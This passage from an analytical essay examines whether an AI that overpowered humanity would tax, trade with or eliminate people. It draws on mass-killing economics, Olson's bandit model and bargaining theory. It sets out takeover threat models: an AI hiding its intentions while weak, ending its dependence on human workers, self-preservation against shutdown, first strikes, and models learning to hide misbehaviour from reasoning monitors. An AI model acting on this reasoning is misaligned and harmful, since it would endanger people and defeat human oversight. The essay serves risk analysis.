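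Gold later gave Darfur the resource income it had lacked. Prospectors found rich seams near the surface after 2011, and the biggest mines were at Jebel Amir in North Darfur. Prendergast, Ismail and Kumar (2013), in *The Economics of Ethnic Cleansing in Darfur*, describe how Janjaweed forces fought the Beni Hussein for the gold there in January 2013, driving thousands of people from their homes. The Beni Hussein are Arab herders, so the gold seems to have mattered more in this case than the division between Arabs and non-Arabs, the focus of most accounts of the earlier killing.

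The commander of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary army that grew out of the Janjaweed, took over the Jebel Amir gold mines in 2017. His forces went to war with the Sudanese army in April 2023. United Nations experts estimate that they and allied militias killed 10,000 to 15,000 people that year in the city of El Geneina, where they singled out the Masalit. The gold may help explain how they paid for the war, but it does not explain why they targeted the Masalit in a city roughly 100 miles from the mines.

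### Evidence from many countries

A single case with this many causes is weak evidence, so the statistical comparisons matter. The standard data come from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that counts about 50 episodes of mass killing since the Second World War, with between 12 and 25 million civilian deaths. Esteban and colleagues report that oil, gas and diamonds make mass killing more likely, both when they compare countries and when they compare individual ethnic groups. The group comparison is more informative because groups in the same country live under the same government.

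The evidence on labor productivity is less direct. Several studies that Esteban and colleagues review find fewer mass killings in richer countries, as the model predicts, and others find larger refugee flows from countries where farm workers produce little. But Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat found in 2006 that the risk of mass killing is greatest at intermediate levels of income. If low productivity were the main cause, the risk should be greatest in the poorest countries. Those countries may be safer because their governments have fewer rents to fight over or lack the means to kill on a large scale.

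National income is also a poor measure of what people's work is worth to their rulers. It includes income from oil, so a country can look productive even when most people's work produces little. Richer countries tend to have stronger courts and freer elections, which could prevent mass killing even if the government didn't need taxpayers. War also reduces output, so some countries may be poor because of the violence. A convincing test would have to separate labor income from resource income, then find changes in labor income that were unrelated to politics.

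Results in this field can be fragile. Most earlier studies concluded that autocracies commit more mass killings than democracies. Esteban and colleagues found, in the 2010 version of their paper, that this difference was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the persistence of killing from year to year and some other differences among countries. With only about 50 episodes to study, reclassifying a few debatable ones could also change a result.

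Some of the worst episodes do not fit the model well. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had no oil and depended almost entirely on farm labor, yet about a fifth of its population died from 1975 to 1979. In Rwanda, where the government had little resource income, extremists killed at least half a million people in 1994. Rwanda's scarce land can count as a resource in the model, but defining the term that broadly makes the theory difficult to refute.

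Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay put more weight on military strategy. In a 2004 study, they found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when they faced strong guerrillas with popular support. Such a government kills civilians because they give the guerrillas food, shelter and information. This motive can exist whether or not the civilians' labor is valuable to the government, and it weakens if civilians cannot help an armed resistance.

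The data fall short of our question mainly because no government since 1945 has ruled people whose work was worthless to it. Even rulers rich in oil needed farmers to feed their cities and young men to fill their armies. The statistics compare governments that needed their people's work more with those that needed it less, so using them to predict what happens when β reaches zero means extrapolating beyond anything observed.

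### Civil wars and invasions

According to a count in the 2010 paper, mass killing occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 and in none of the 23 wars between states. If both kinds of war were equally likely to involve mass killing, the chance of finding none in 23 interstate wars would be about 1 in 10,000. The Korean War of 1950–53 did involve mass killing, but it came before the period counted and, as the economists note, had much in common with a civil war.

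Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after the fighting. The two sides of a civil war usually go on living in the same country, where the size of each group affects its share of the budget. The citizens of a defeated foreign state have no claim on the victor's budget, so the victor gains nothing by reducing their number.

On this explanation, the model's main motive for killing would apply to a conqueror who annexes a country and has to grant its people citizenship or a fixed share of the oil money, but not to one who takes an oil field and owes the local people nothing. In Angell's example, Germany annexed Alsace-Lorraine and granted its people citizenship, but it gained taxpayers whose labor was valuable.

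But the count makes foreign conquerors look better than they should. Few states since 1945 have tried to keep another state's territory, so in most of the 23 wars the victor had no conquered population to rule or remove. The result also depends on how conflicts are classified. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975 and annexed it the following year, and at least 100,000 Timorese died because of the conflict, most of them from hunger and disease. Since the count shows no mass killing in any interstate war, it must either class East Timor as an internal conflict or omit these deaths.

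A foreign conqueror can also have motives that the model omits. The German officials who planned in 1941 to starve Soviet cities wanted the food the inhabitants ate, even though they did not expect to share a budget with them. A conqueror can gain by removing people who have no political claim on him if they use land, water or energy that he wants.

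## An AI that still depends on people

An AI that overpowered humanity in late 2026 would need human workers even more than Sudan's rulers did. People mine the quartz for silicon wafers, run the factories that etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centers and power plants. They also replace whatever wears out. If they all stopped working, the power would soon fail and the AI would shut down.

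Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. She thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world before they reach that point. Such an AI could defeat organized human resistance and rule people, but it would destroy itself if it killed them all.

### The work people still do

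Nobody has counted how many people it takes to keep today's AI running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses tens of millions. Lee thinks the work is too scattered for a small group to do. Somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a machine there jams, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable.

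Tens of millions of workers are at most about 1 percent of humanity. They rely on farmers, doctors and teachers, so the AI would indirectly need more people, but perhaps not everyone. The German planners of 1941 meant to starve the northern cities but keep Ukraine's farmers alive.

Some of the work depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

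*What work can robots do?* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. A robot can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the result, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person. General repair work, which an AI would need to keep itself running, is among the jobs robots do worst.

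### How long the dependence could last

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee is more concerned about the limits of their bodies. Human hands are very sensitive and heal when cut, and a person can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is too expensive for most jobs. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest.

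Even very capable robots would take years to manufacture in large numbers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. The world's current output of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year. If robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027, the researchers think 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible by the end of 2030.

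At 10 million robots a year, replacing 30 million workers one for one would take three years if the robots lasted that long. If each robot wore out after a year, there would never be more than 10 million working at once. Cotra's ten-year estimate therefore fits these figures only if robots improve greatly in the next few years and become much more durable.

Anthropic's study points to a much slower change. If robot prices keep falling as they have, robots will take forty years to become cost-competitive for 10 percent of job tasks. The forecast assumes that prices fall about 3 percent a year, according to *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), a Korean news report on the study. That adds up to about 70 percent over forty years. Prices could fall much faster, since Chinese makers of four-legged robots have already undercut America's Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent. An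 AI that wanted independence might also build robots that no business would find worth buying.

Neither forecast includes robots that build more robots. Daily Baltic's *Robots could build the factories that sideline human workers* (2026) describes the idea of an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories speed up growth by making the equipment for more automated factories. Denain and Rivière expect this to shorten their timelines once enough capable robots exist, but they did not model it, and they assumed that ordinary human engineers would run the expansion. Cotra says a very capable AI might skip conventional robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves. The evidence from 2026 fits Lee's caution better, but it comes from an industry that people still run.

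### Why a lasting ruler taxes

As long as a dominant AI depends on human workers, it has a reason to keep them alive and productive. The economist Mancur Olson described the same incentive in a 1993 article about bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out can collect every year. He does better by taking only part of each harvest, since people who expect to lose all of it will plant very little. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects preferred his rule to the raids of a roving bandit called White Wolf.

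A settled ruler also gains by making people more productive. If he takes 40 percent of their output, he receives 40 cents of each additional dollar they produce, so he will pay for roads and clinics as long as each dollar spent raises output by at least $2.50. A ruler who collects nothing from people's work has no such reason to spend on them.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's argument to an AI that is far stronger than humanity and cares nothing for human welfare. In the model, the AI wants zinc, which people produce. If it takes everything now, it gets S this year but only s each year after, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. If it taxes them instead, it gets T every year.

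Let δ be the AI's discount factor. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and looting is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of looting, and the left side reflects the output that looting destroys in later years. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 5, δ must be at least 60/95, or about 0.63. An AI with a discount factor of 0.7 would value taxing at 133 and looting at 112, so it would tax.

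The table shows how the required patience changes when S stays at 100.

| Situation | T | s | Lowest δ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable labor | 40 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Less valuable labor | 20 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Labor of little value | 10 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Worthless labor | 0 | 0 | No δ below 1 is enough |

In the last row, the AI still gains 100 by looting, because people own land, metal and machines even when their work is worth nothing. The AI has no future taxes to lose, so it takes everything at once.

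Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. If he is right, people could keep this protection until their labor had lost most of its value. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI may feel pressure to act soon if it knows a newer version will replace it. Malenkov had a similar reason to dismantle East German factories quickly.

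Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a short-sighted AI that did become dominant would be more likely to loot. Whether the proposal is a good idea overall depends on how much it reduces the chance that an AI becomes dominant.

His model also leaves out what the AI could do with the things it seizes. In the model, an AI that has looted receives only what people go on producing. If its own machines could use the land and equipment to earn 50 a year, it would gain more that way than from a tax of 40, and it would not choose to tax however patient it was. Georgia's settlers were in roughly this position once they could grow cotton on Creek land.

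### Punishment, rivals and payment in advance

Thompson considers three other situations. In the first, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or cutting off its electricity. The AI then trades for zinc instead of stealing it, provided that people are better off punishing a theft than tolerating it. This protection works even if human labor is worthless, but it requires people to be strong enough to punish the AI, and a dominant AI could stop them from doing so.

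In the second situation, several equally strong AIs each control a territory. If one takes too much, people move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less, so a sufficiently patient AI takes little enough that people stay. The condition is the same as for taxing, except that s is now what the AI can take each year after people have left.

Rivalry between empires helped the Creeks in a similar way, but a ruler can stop people from leaving, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall. Thompson acknowledges that AIs might also collude. A rival has a reason to compete for people only if it gains from having them. When labor is worthless, refugees need food and space but offer nothing in return, unless they can bring valuable property with them.

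The third situation is harder for people, because the AI has only one chance to take from them and no stake in their future. Thompson borrows his solution from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for them to produce it.

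The AI will pay in advance if the delayed purchase is worth at least as much to it as ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. Suppose the purchase is worth 50 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI will then pay in advance if it values later delivery at least 60 percent as much as immediate delivery.

This works like the Ruhr miners' refusal to work, except that people stop producing before anyone tries to take their output. It has the same weakness, because a strong enough ruler may be able to force people to work. Thompson replies that a patient slaveholder would feed his slaves, provide medical care and avoid cruelty that reduced their output. I.G. Farben did not treat prisoners this way at its plant near Auschwitz, because the SS could replace those who became too sick to work. People also cannot withhold things that already exist, such as mines, farmland and power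 plants.

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot flee, and the AI is impatient. If human output lost its value, the effect could be the same as that of the last two conditions, because rivals would have no reason to compete for people and even a patient AI would have no reason to prefer taxing them. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly, suggesting that people might pay it to limit the harm it does.

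### When reliance on human repair favors helpful AI

Dependence on people could affect an AI's behavior even if the AI did not calculate the value of their work. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), AI systems that help people can become more common simply because people repair them after a failure.

Lo and Zhao group copies of an AI that share training and infrastructure into a lineage. The copies can all fail at once, for instance if their shared software or power supply breaks down. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents simultaneously on a single mathematics problem, which gives an idea of how many copies one fault could affect.

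In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. A failure hits the whole lineage with probability p. Helping slows the lineage's growth in normal times, but people are more likely to restore helpful copies after a failure. A lineage that never helped would grow faster until its first failure and then disappear, if people restored only helpful copies and it could not restore itself.

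Let a be the lineage's own capacity to restore copies and h the capacity that people provide. If people always restore helpful copies and never restore the others, and offer no other reward, the share of helpful behavior that gives the fastest long-run growth is

p/c − (1 − p) × a/h

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance, and the second subtracts the insurance that the lineage can provide for itself.

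Suppose failures occur in 2 percent of cycles and helping takes 10 percent of a copy's resources. If the AI relies entirely on people for repair, selection favors helping 20 percent of the time. If the AI can do a tenth as much repair as people can, that share falls to about 10 percent, and if it can do about a fifth as much, the share falls to zero. In this example, people stop benefiting from being needed while they still provide most of the repair capacity.

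People also have to tell which copies have helped them. With the same numbers and no self-repair, they must repair helpful copies more than about 86 percent of the time and unhelpful ones less than 14 percent. Below that accuracy, unhelpful copies get too much repair. Checking takes effort, and people who check may gain no more from helpful AI than those who don't. Lo and Zhao show that people can therefore stop checking even though everyone would be better off if they continued.

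The AI's dependence can disappear in two ways. First, a lineage can invest in its own repair capacity instead of helping people. With perfect checking, selection favors whichever option provides more repair per unit of resources, and switches completely when the two are equal. Second, the number of AI copies can grow until there is too little human repair for all of them. In the example, if self-repair starts at a tenth of the human capacity available to each copy, doubling the number of copies halves that capacity, so self-repair becomes a fifth of it and the reason to help almost disappears. If the AI can keep growing without human repair, the loss becomes permanent.

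An AI's complete dependence on people still gives them some protection when it is not very helpful. If it harms people so much that their numbers fall, they can repair fewer of its copies. Failures then reduce the number of copies, which gives people a chance to recover. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, an AI with no ability to repair itself cannot drive the human population to zero, but one that can sustain its own growth may. Within ten human generations, selection came to favor enough helpful behavior to sustain human population growth in only 52 percent of 1,000 simulations with substantial self-repair.

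These results are for an invented population, and nobody has measured p, c or the repair capacities for real systems. Today people reward useful AI mainly by buying it and expanding its use, and less by repairing it. Lo and Zhao find that when such rewards fully make up for what an AI gives up by helping, selection favors helping all the time. That may describe the present market better than the repair example does. But people must still judge AI behavior accurately, and strict penalties can favor systems that merely look helpful or escape the checks. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

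### What comparative advantage guarantees

Thompson assumes that a much more capable AI would still want human output, and he bases this on comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

Suppose an AI has a machine that can produce either 10 engineering designs or 100 tons of zinc in a year, and a person can produce either 0.01 designs or 1 ton of zinc. The machine is a hundred times better at zinc and a thousand times better at designs. The AI gives up a tenth of a design for each ton of zinc its machine makes, but the person gives up only a hundredth. If the AI trades the person between a hundredth and a tenth of a design for each ton of zinc, both gain.

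In the example, the AI will give no more than a tenth of a design for a ton of zinc, so that is the most the person can earn for a year's work. If the person needs two-tenths of a design to buy a year's food and shelter, they cannot live on that wage. People may therefore be unable to survive on what they earn, even though comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is better for both sides than no trade.

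People who own farmland could feed themselves and treat the trade as extra income. Those who need to rent land or buy energy may have to bid against an AI that would use the same land for solar panels or data centers. Their cost of living could then rise while their wages fell.

The principle also assumes that ownership is respected. It compares trade with no trade and leaves out the possibility that the stronger side takes what it wants, which happened to the Cherokees even though they were productive.

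Finally, the argument relies on machine time being scarce. If the AI can cheaply build another machine, it doesn't have to give up any designs to produce zinc, and it will pay a person no more per ton than the new machine would cost. It also has to count the cost of instructing people and correcting their mistakes. If those costs exceed the value of the work, there are no gains from trade.

### Low-valued and worthless labor

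In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens to wages once machines can do every kind of valuable work. As computing power expands in his model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. Labor's share of national income approaches zero because the economy grows with computing power, which increases faster than the number of workers.

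Labor's share of income can fall close to zero without wages falling. This would happen if the economy became a thousand times larger while wages stayed the same. Workers would then have almost no power to disrupt the economy by striking, but each of them could still produce more than it cost to support them.

Such labor has little value, but it is not worthless. Suppose a machine can do a person's job for $30,000 a year, and keeping and supervising the person costs $15,000. The person is worth $15,000 a year to the ruler. If the machine's cost falls to $10,000, the person's work still saves the ruler $10,000, but that is less than the cost of keeping them, so their labor is worthless to the ruler. The cost of keeping someone includes the value of the land, water and energy they use, so labor can also become worthless if the AI finds better uses for those resources.

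*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) similarly distinguishes three stages of automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can barely keep it going without people, *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. At supremacy, people's help is no longer worth their food and the trouble of dealing with them. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner only slows a chess program down.

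An AI stops depending on people before their labor becomes worthless. If its chip, power and mining industries had only reached adequacy, it could survive without people, but at first it would lose most of its output. A patient AI would still have a good reason to tax them. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the later stages could follow once AI had spread to enough places and had enough robots to operate. People's labor might then become worthless soon after the AI could survive without them.

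Before that, physical labor may become more valuable. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes scenarios for 2030 that Anthropic published. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work, and knowledge workers' wages stall while everyone else's rise. In the most extreme, AI does almost all knowledge work, the economy grows 15 percent a year, and unemployment climbs far above the level of a typical recession. Anthropic (2026) notes in a policy paper that economists' models range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse.

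These scenarios describe what employers would pay while the law still protects people and their property. Under those conditions, an unemployed person can still own shares or vote. Those rights would give little protection against an AI that could ignore the law, and the value of the person's work would matter much more.

### The motive to become independent

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI determined to preserve itself would have good reason to end its dependence on people, because people could otherwise shut it down. It might make a mutually beneficial deal with them while it was weak, but the deal would probably last only until it could take over. They compare AI to an invasive species. A predator needs some of its prey to stay alive, but an invader that competes with native species for the same niche does not need them.

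Patience makes this problem worse. Suppose the AI collects 40 a year by taxing people. It could instead spend 200 once on machines that would use the same land and bring in 60 a year, starting the next year. The extra 20 a year justifies the expense if the AI's discount factor is above about 0.91. With the earlier numbers, an AI with a discount factor between 0.63 and 0.91 would keep taxing people, while a more patient one would tax them only until the machines were ready. If the machines cost 50 instead of 200, the 0.91 limit would fall to about 0.71.

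The AI might want to replace people with machines even if the machines produced less, because machines would not go on strike. France replaced the Ruhr's striking railwaymen for this reason.

People who expected this could refuse to build the robots, or strike while the AI still needed their labor. This is Fearon's problem of agreements that will not last, and it gives a weak AI a reason to hide its intentions. But people may end the AI's dependence on them without any encouragement from it. Cotra expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own work because it is faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Daily Baltic describes how workers can wear cameras that record their movements to train robots.

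As automation spreads, the AI would depend on fewer people. Cotra thinks there is a big difference between needing a million workers and needing a thousand. An AI that needed only a thousand could bribe or coerce them, and a strike by everyone else would not hurt it.

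## An AI that needs no human workers

Once machines can do the work of the last thousand people an AI depends on, it no longer needs human labor. The economist Garett Jones has suggested a reason for optimism about powerful AI. Strong countries could overpower weak ones today, but they mostly trade with them because war is costly and trade is profitable. He sees no obvious reason why this should change for the even more powerful.

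The economic case against conquest might fail once machines can replace human workers. Most income today comes from people's work, and a smaller part comes from land, minerals and machines. A country's people are therefore its most valuable asset, and they are also the hardest to steal. If the United States conquered Mexico and killed or expelled its inhabitants, it would destroy most of what makes Mexico worth having, and if it tried to rule them, it would face a long and expensive occupation. But once a machine can do any job, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs to run. People will then live mainly on what they own, which is much easier to steal than their work. A conqueror that kills or expels the inhabitants can even replace them with its own machines and trade with those.

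Suppose a country earns 70 a year from work and 30 from property. An invader who drives out the population gets at most 30. If machines cut the income from work to 5 and raise the income from property to 200, the invader gets up to 200 of the 205.

On this argument, property becomes easier to seize, but the army guarding it doesn't necessarily become easier to beat. Property is also harder to seize than the argument implies, since its owners can wreck it first, as the Soviets did with the oil wells at Maikop. Chip factories would be easier to wreck than oil wells because they are more delicate.

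### Costs that disappear or shrink

A self-sufficient AI loses nothing when people strike, work slowly, emigrate or stop inventing. Unlike Olson's stationary bandit, it also has no tax base to protect.

Repression is more complicated, because people who do no useful work can still cut cables. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on military technology and political power, suggests that automation could make repression easy. Robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and software may find dissenters with little effort. The essay compares this to the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, so that they feel less sympathy. The Soviet authorities did something similar at Vorkuta when they brought in soldiers who spoke no Russian. Machines would be even harder to befriend or bribe, and Galtung's chain of nonviolence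 depends on someone in the ruler's service who can be swayed.

The essay predicts that mass protests will become easy to ignore, but that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems. A reader objected that no practical number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless their owner was willing to kill or displace the inhabitants. The attacks on Iraq's pipelines support this objection. But insurgents in Iraq survived partly because American soldiers could not tell them from their neighbors, and cheap surveillance would help an occupier do so. The objection also doesn't apply to an owner willing to kill or displace the inhabitants, and an AI that does not need them has no economic reason to keep them where they are.

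Less expensive policing could even make removing people less attractive. In the constructed example from the first section, a conqueror who has already won gains 25 from ruling people whose labor is worthless and 45 from removing them. If automated policing cuts what he spends on repression from 15 to 2, ruling them brings 38. That is still less than 45, because the people use resources worth 10. If they could live on resources worth 2, he could take the other 8. Ruling them would then bring 46, so he would no longer gain by removing them, though they would live under constant surveillance.

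### Costs that remain

The cost of winning a war does not depend on the value of the losers' labor. According to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), an AI could ignore that cost only if it had weapons that were cheap to make and deadly to people but left the world's resources intact. The weapons would also have to work before people could destroy what they were about to lose.

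An AI that fell short of this could suffer serious damage even in victory. It depends on power plants and data centers, which are large, fixed and easy to find. A self-sufficient AI could repair them without people, but repairs would take time and use machines it wanted for other work. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prolong their protection with a "dead hand", a system that automatically destroys valuable resources if an AI takes over. The system would have to withstand an AI that is very good at breaking into computers, and it could go off by accident.

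An AI that attacks without being sure of winning also risks what it already has. Suppose it owns assets worth 500. Seizing people's property would add 70 after subtracting the damage and the cost of fighting, while trading with them for resources would add 20. If defeat means losing everything, attacking is better than trading only when the chance of defeat is below about 9 percent. An AI with assets of 1,000 would need that chance to be below about 5 percent, because it has more to lose.

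But this assumes that peace is safe for the AI. Suppose peace carries a 10 percent risk that people will later shut the AI down and take its assets. The AI with assets of 500 would then attack even with a 17 percent chance of defeat. People who can still threaten an AI may deter it or provoke it, depending on whether it expects them to use that power even if it keeps the peace.

Rival AIs can deter an attack too. A war might leave the victor weak enough for a rival to attack, or the rival might defend people to stop the attacker from taking their land and energy. Kuwait had protectors of this kind in 1991. But a rival that doesn't need people either may prefer to divide their property with the attacker.

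Finally, an AI that fights still faces the opportunity cost that Coe and Markowitz found so important for the United States in the Gulf. This cost may be small if the AI wins quickly. It is largest if the AI could get energy and metals without fighting, such as by building in deserts or mining the seabed.

People who produce nothing are protected only by the damage a war would do, as in Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing. That damage might still be large enough to make a settlement attractive to both sides.

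### Why a settlement could fail

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model to this situation. He assumes the AI's goals conflict with people's, and that the AI can anticipate what its opponents will do and is roughly as powerful as humanity. War destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. If the AI wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. As in Fearon's version, both sides could do better by settling, because war would destroy part of what they are fighting over.

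Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humanity. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the cost of conflict falls as the gap in power grows. Under his formula, an AI with a 90 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of the resources expects 72 percent from fighting, so people could keep as much as 28 percent. If its chance of winning is 99 percent and war destroys 1 percent, a bargaining range still exists, but people could keep about 2 percent at most. The paper therefore applies best to the years before an AI becomes dominant, or to a dominant AI that people could still hurt badly.

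Even when a good settlement exists, the two sides may not reach it, for example because they disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance, people think they have a 60 percent chance, and war would destroy a fifth of everything. The AI will demand at least 64 percent of the total and people at least 48 percent. That adds up to 112 percent, so no division can satisfy both. When war destroys a fifth, no deal is possible if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

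Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement to be unusually common between people and AI. They have never fought a war, so neither has a record to study. Scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to military strength, and researchers understand little about how AI systems form plans. The weapons may be unfamiliar, since biological weapons are useless against computers. People may also refuse to believe that something they built as a tool could beat them. Each side has the usual reasons to bluff, and bluffing works better when the other side has little evidence to check the bluff against.

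Uncertainty about who would win can make war less likely or more likely. An AI that doubts it would win has a reason to keep the peace, but if an AI and a human government are both too confident of winning, they may fight a war that neither would choose if they agreed on the odds.

A settlement can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose people and an AI have 100 to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of each amount and give the winner the rest. People have a 70 percent chance of winning now, but only 10 percent next year. If they fight now, they can expect 112. If they wait, the AI can offer them the whole 100 this year, but next year it can limit them to 8, the amount they could then expect from fighting. The total of 108 is less than they can expect from war now, so they attack. If their chance next year fell only to 40 percent, the AI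 would have to leave them at least 32 that year, and the two sides could reach a deal.

In this example the AI cannot secure peace even by giving up everything it has today, because people know it will not leave next year's share alone. The AI can work this out too, so it may attack first. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a rival before it became more dangerous. He expects AI to gain power quickly because more data and computing make it more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that bargaining can handle gradual shifts in power, so sudden shifts are more dangerous.

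Some concessions between people and an AI would shift power in every later dispute. People would gain power if the AI accepted an off-switch and lose it if they let the AI improve itself. Compromise is difficult because even a partial concession changes who would win. Letting an AI become self-sufficient is a concession of this kind, because people could no longer threaten to stop work or withhold repairs.

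Goldstein's remaining problem is how far a war would go once it started. He borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by stopping at conspicuous lines, such as a coast or the first use of a nuclear weapon. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

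In wars between people, there are usually limits that both sides recognize. Each side has cities, civilians and prisoners, so each can spare the other's in the hope that its own will be spared. An AI may have none of these, and its data centers may stand inside human cities. People would therefore find it hard to offer the AI anything comparable in return for sparing their civilians.

Goldstein proposes remedies for each problem. Governments could measure AI capabilities better and limit how fast they grow. They could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could stop at a border. They could also publish a price list that matched each human city to a group of computers, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. These precautions would be sensible against an opponent of similar strength, but the price list works only if people can still destroy the computers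 on it.

### Rights that make peace more valuable

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI a larger stake in peace before that point. They start with a world where AI has no legal rights and its owner can delete it at will. Each side then faces the following choice.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People get 5,000, AI gets 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People get 0, AI gets 5,000 | 3,000 each |

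Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

A contract not to attack would be useless, since no court would survive to punish whoever broke it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce that bargain. If each trade brings each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AI systems privacy or the right to copy and improve themselves, because an AI could use these to become much stronger quickly or in secret.

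In their simple model, Salib and Goldstein ignore the AI's impatience and say that including it would generally just mean more trades. That holds only if the AI is patient. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a present value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value next year's gains at no less than about 80 percent of today's. If each trade brought only 0.3, that minimum would rise to about 98 percent, and if trade brought nothing, no amount of patience would be enough.

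Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the proposal is therefore weakest against an AI that needs no human workers. People and AI could still trade resources, they point out, but only until each resource had reached whoever valued it most. After that, peace would depend on human labor keeping some value. They think comparative advantage could preserve that value for a long time, provided the AI is short of something people do not need. An AI short of specialized chips could hire people and pay them in energy. An AI short of energy would rather do the work itself, and its strongest incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark."

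Their result also requires that neither side know in advance which trade will be the last. An AI that can foresee when human labor will become worthless can also foresee when it will gain more from attacking than from the remaining trades. People can foresee this too and may attack first. Even when trade is valuable, each side does better to attack if it expects the other to, so the law has to convince each side that the other prefers peace.

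Other writers have tried to make such rights safer or more durable. Critics worry that a legal right to exist would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that human rights often conflict, and that the legal process for resolving those conflicts could also cover AI. That would answer the legal objection, but a dominant AI could ignore a court's ruling.

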